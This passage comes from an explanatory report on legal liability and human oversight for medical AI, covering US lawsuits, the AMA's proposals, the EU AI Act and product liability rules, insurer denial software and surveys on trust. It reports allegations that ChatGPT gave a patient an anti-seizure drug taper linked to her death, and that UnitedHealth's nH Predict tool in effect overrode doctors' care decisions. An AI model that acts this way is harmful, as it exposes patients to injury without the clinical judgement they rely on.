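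### When the AI acts alone

If no doctor saw the renewal, the developer loses its best defences. It cannot argue that a clinician kept the final decision, as in the Alabama case, or that a learned intermediary received the warnings. Etkin and Joralemon write that a manufacturer then owes its duty directly to the patient, but that it is unsettled whether strict product liability, negligence or some other theory applies to AI developers.

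The most relevant ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 a federal district court held that a chatbot can count as a product in a design-defect claim, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. This was an early ruling on whether the claim could proceed, and it did not concern a prescription. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

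Newer lawsuits allege harm that more closely resembles a dosing error. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They argue that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a similar accusation from July, and both remain allegations.

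Courts have also not decided what counts as careless behaviour by software. They could compare the lisinopril agent with a reasonable doctor, who would have asked what "two" meant, or with other software on the market. Mello suggests that an opaque model that performs poorly may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. If she is right, developers could benefit legally from making their systems hard to inspect.

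For now, hospitals expect to pay when an AI tool causes harm. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between health systems and AI labs over who will control agents and be responsible for them. Anderson says that health care providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Utah's waiver for named prescribers does not change this, because it protects them only from discipline by the state.

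### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink" because the clinician draws blame away from the people who designed, sold and installed the system. Their white paper reports on Shared CAIRE, a British project that studied how AI tools affect the clinicians who use them.

The researchers staged mock consultations between experienced clinicians and actors. The clinicians had to decide whether to move a patient with diabetes to insulin or advise a caesarean section. Each clinician worked through three scenarios, using arrangements randomly selected from a set of six that ranged from no AI to a chatbot that interviewed the patient beforehand. The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers controlled what it displayed.

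Clinicians generally preferred the version that displayed relevant facts and risk figures without recommending anything. They disliked a black-and-white answer to a complicated case, and doubted that the software had considered what the patient wanted. Clinicians and patient representatives widely agreed that the clinician would be liable for any harm. Lawton and colleagues think this is correct under current British law, even when the system was a major cause of the harm.

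The paper makes seven recommendations. The most far-reaching is that AI tools should give clinicians information but no recommendations until Parliament has reformed product liability. The paper also recommends that developers train clinicians and explain what data they used and where they tested the tool, and that official guidance make clear that nobody has to defer to the AI. It proposes "clinician responsibility plus", in which clinicians would share liability with designers, producers and the organisations that deploy the system.

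The argument about control is convincing, because a doctor cannot retrain the model and usually did not choose it. The ban on recommendations is harder to defend. Information can also put pressure on a doctor, and one participant who disagreed with the information-only version still felt guilty and "exposed". A ban would also deprive patients of tools such as AI Consult, which reduced treatment errors in Nairobi. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, has an interest in the question because it is linked to an organisation that defends doctors against negligence claims.

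### Making the developer pay

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for legislation to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Manufacturers and vendors would be liable for the harm, and would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a hospital cover a vendor's losses.

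The argument for holding developers of autonomous systems liable is that when no clinician makes the decision, the developer is usually best able to prevent the next error and can fix the system for every patient at once. Doctronic has already obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability.

Insurance would also cost more when evidence is lacking. Suppose each serious injury costs $100,000 in compensation. If the risk is one in 10,000, the developer needs to set aside $10 per patient. But after 250 patients without serious harm, the risk could still be as high as 1.2%, which would require $1,200 per patient. An insurer would therefore want far more data than the first phase of Utah's pilot provides. A narrow system with a measured error rate, such as IDx-DR, would be much easier to insure.

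If developers are liable only when their system acts alone, as proposed, a company can avoid liability by paying a doctor to approve everything. Lawton and colleagues warn against this use of a clinician as a final checkpoint. A better rule would base liability on who could realistically have caught the error. For the lisinopril renewal, the court would consider whether the approval screen displayed the potassium result and how long the doctor had to read it.

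The AMA's protection from liability for doctors could also go too far, because a doctor who used the product as intended but never looked at the potassium was still careless. Mello adds that uncertainty about liability raises developers' cost of capital, which affects which products reach patients and at what price. Developers might therefore be better off with clear liability rules, even stricter ones, than with the present confusion.

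### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. AI software is generally "high-risk" under the Act if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment. Under Article 14, its maker must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

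The Act requires the degree of human oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a human to approve each medical decision. A renewal agent at level 5 could comply, but its maker would have to show that staff could monitor and stop it in practice.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already cover, including medical devices.

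Developers are already bound by the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before it goes on sale. Europe has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support that a doctor can review. A tool that lists alternatives to lisinopril could therefore need a certificate in the EU but be exempt from device regulation in the US.

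After an injury, European courts distinguish between a faulty product and a careless doctor. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that doctors do not guarantee that a device works and are liable only for breaching their own duties. But there are no professional standards for using AI yet, and a doctor can hardly recognise an error in an opaque system.

The EU has made it easier to sue the manufacturer. Directive 2024/2853 extends product liability to software, including AI, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the patient shows to be likely, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* slightly overstates the reform when it describes it as sparing victims from proving a specific algorithmic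 defect. *Beyond Automation* notes that how well the reform works will partly depend on how each country puts it into national law. Britain has left the EU and still uses rules based on the 1985 directive, which is why Lawton and colleagues want reform there.

### When an insurer's software decides

An insurer can change a patient's treatment by refusing to pay for it. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. An insurer's software may help process a request, but it must take account of the individual patient and may not rely only on data about a group.

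The best-known dispute over such software concerns nH Predict, a predictive tool owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how many days of care a patient should need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, and it does not generate text. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

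Lokken's estate and other families allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions, and that patients who appealed got about 90% of denials overturned. That figure, which the press often calls an error rate, covers only the roughly 0.2% of patients who appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are also common among private Medicare plans, where patients appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

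The better evidence is about how staff used the prediction. Internal documents reportedly set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, which is less than five hours for a 19-day stay. Potter writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. That use would be level 1 or 2, but if employees risk discipline for departing from the projection, the software is in effect making the decision.

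In February 2025 a federal court dismissed several of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The court has not yet decided how much influence the algorithm had.

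SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken, even in California, because federal rules override most state insurance law for private Medicare plans. SB 1120 also sets no minimum time for the professional's review. Potter describes a complaint alleging that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, used software to deny claims in batches at about one a second. If that is true, licensed professionals made every decision without exercising professional judgement. In its policy on coverage decisions, the AMA therefore calls for review by physicians with appropriate expertise and opposes using even semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for that review.

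### What people say about trust, and what they do

Patients and clinicians both want human oversight of medical AI, according to survey results in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. About 90% of each group considered it important for human experts to validate the sources behind AI-generated clinical content, and three-quarters of patients worried about unclear accountability if AI contributed to a poor outcome. Wolters Kluwer sells expert-reviewed medical information, so these answers favour its products, and its summary gives no sample size. The question about validating sources also does not directly compare AI that advises with AI that decides.

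People behave less cautiously than their stated wish for human oversight suggests. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or roughly 7% of everyone surveyed, said they had changed their medicines because of what it told them. These are self-reports, but they describe actions taken without a clinician. In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues, which Etkin and Joralemon also cite, lay people could not reliably distinguish inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers, and found both about equally trustworthy. People may sincerely want human oversight and still follow a chatbot, because its advice looks like a doctor's.

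Clinicians' survey answers also differ from what happens in practice. An Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 British doctors found that 54% felt confident about ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with, but when clinicians in the Shared CAIRE consultations had to ignore one in front of a patient, several described doubt, guilt or a loss of confidence. In a Wolters Kluwer survey, 77% of clinicians said they verify AI output, but some clinicians in the Boston trial of AMIE had no chance to read the AI's material before the appointment.

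Few clinicians know what their employer expects of them. Only 27% of those in the Wolters Kluwer survey were aware of a published AI policy at work, and 22% of that group said it set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. That is about 6% of all the clinicians surveyed.

### Whether disclosure raises trust

Patients say disclosure would help. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 64% wanted clear labels when AI plays a part in their care. But their answers were about labels in general, and patients may react differently when their own doctor mentions an AI during an appointment.

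The Shared CAIRE consultations suggest that the effect of disclosure on trust depends on whether the doctor and the AI agree. Some clinicians found it useful to mention the tool when it supported their advice, for example by giving a risk figure for that particular patient. When they disagreed with it, they feared that telling the patient would damage confidence in both the doctor and the tool. A member of the project's patient panel expected the same: "I'm going to lose confidence all round." One actor did not mind which tools the doctor used, while another felt confident partly because the doctor did not seem to be using any. These are impressions from simulations, and nobody measured changes in trust, but they suggest that disclosure can lower trust just when the doctor is doing the most to protect the patient from a bad recommendation.

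Lawton and colleagues conclude that clinicians should decide case by case whether to tell patients about the AI, as they do with other software. There are legal reasons for more openness. Mello warns that patients who feel poorly informed can add a claim for lack of informed consent to a malpractice suit. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* argues that doctors who use a new method must explain its risks in detail.

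The case for discretion also assumes that the doctor has adopted the advice as their own judgement. That is plausible if the doctor checked the potassium and chose the dose. If the software doubled the lisinopril by itself, the patient would be trusting a judgement that no doctor had made, and would need to know that to ask for a second opinion.
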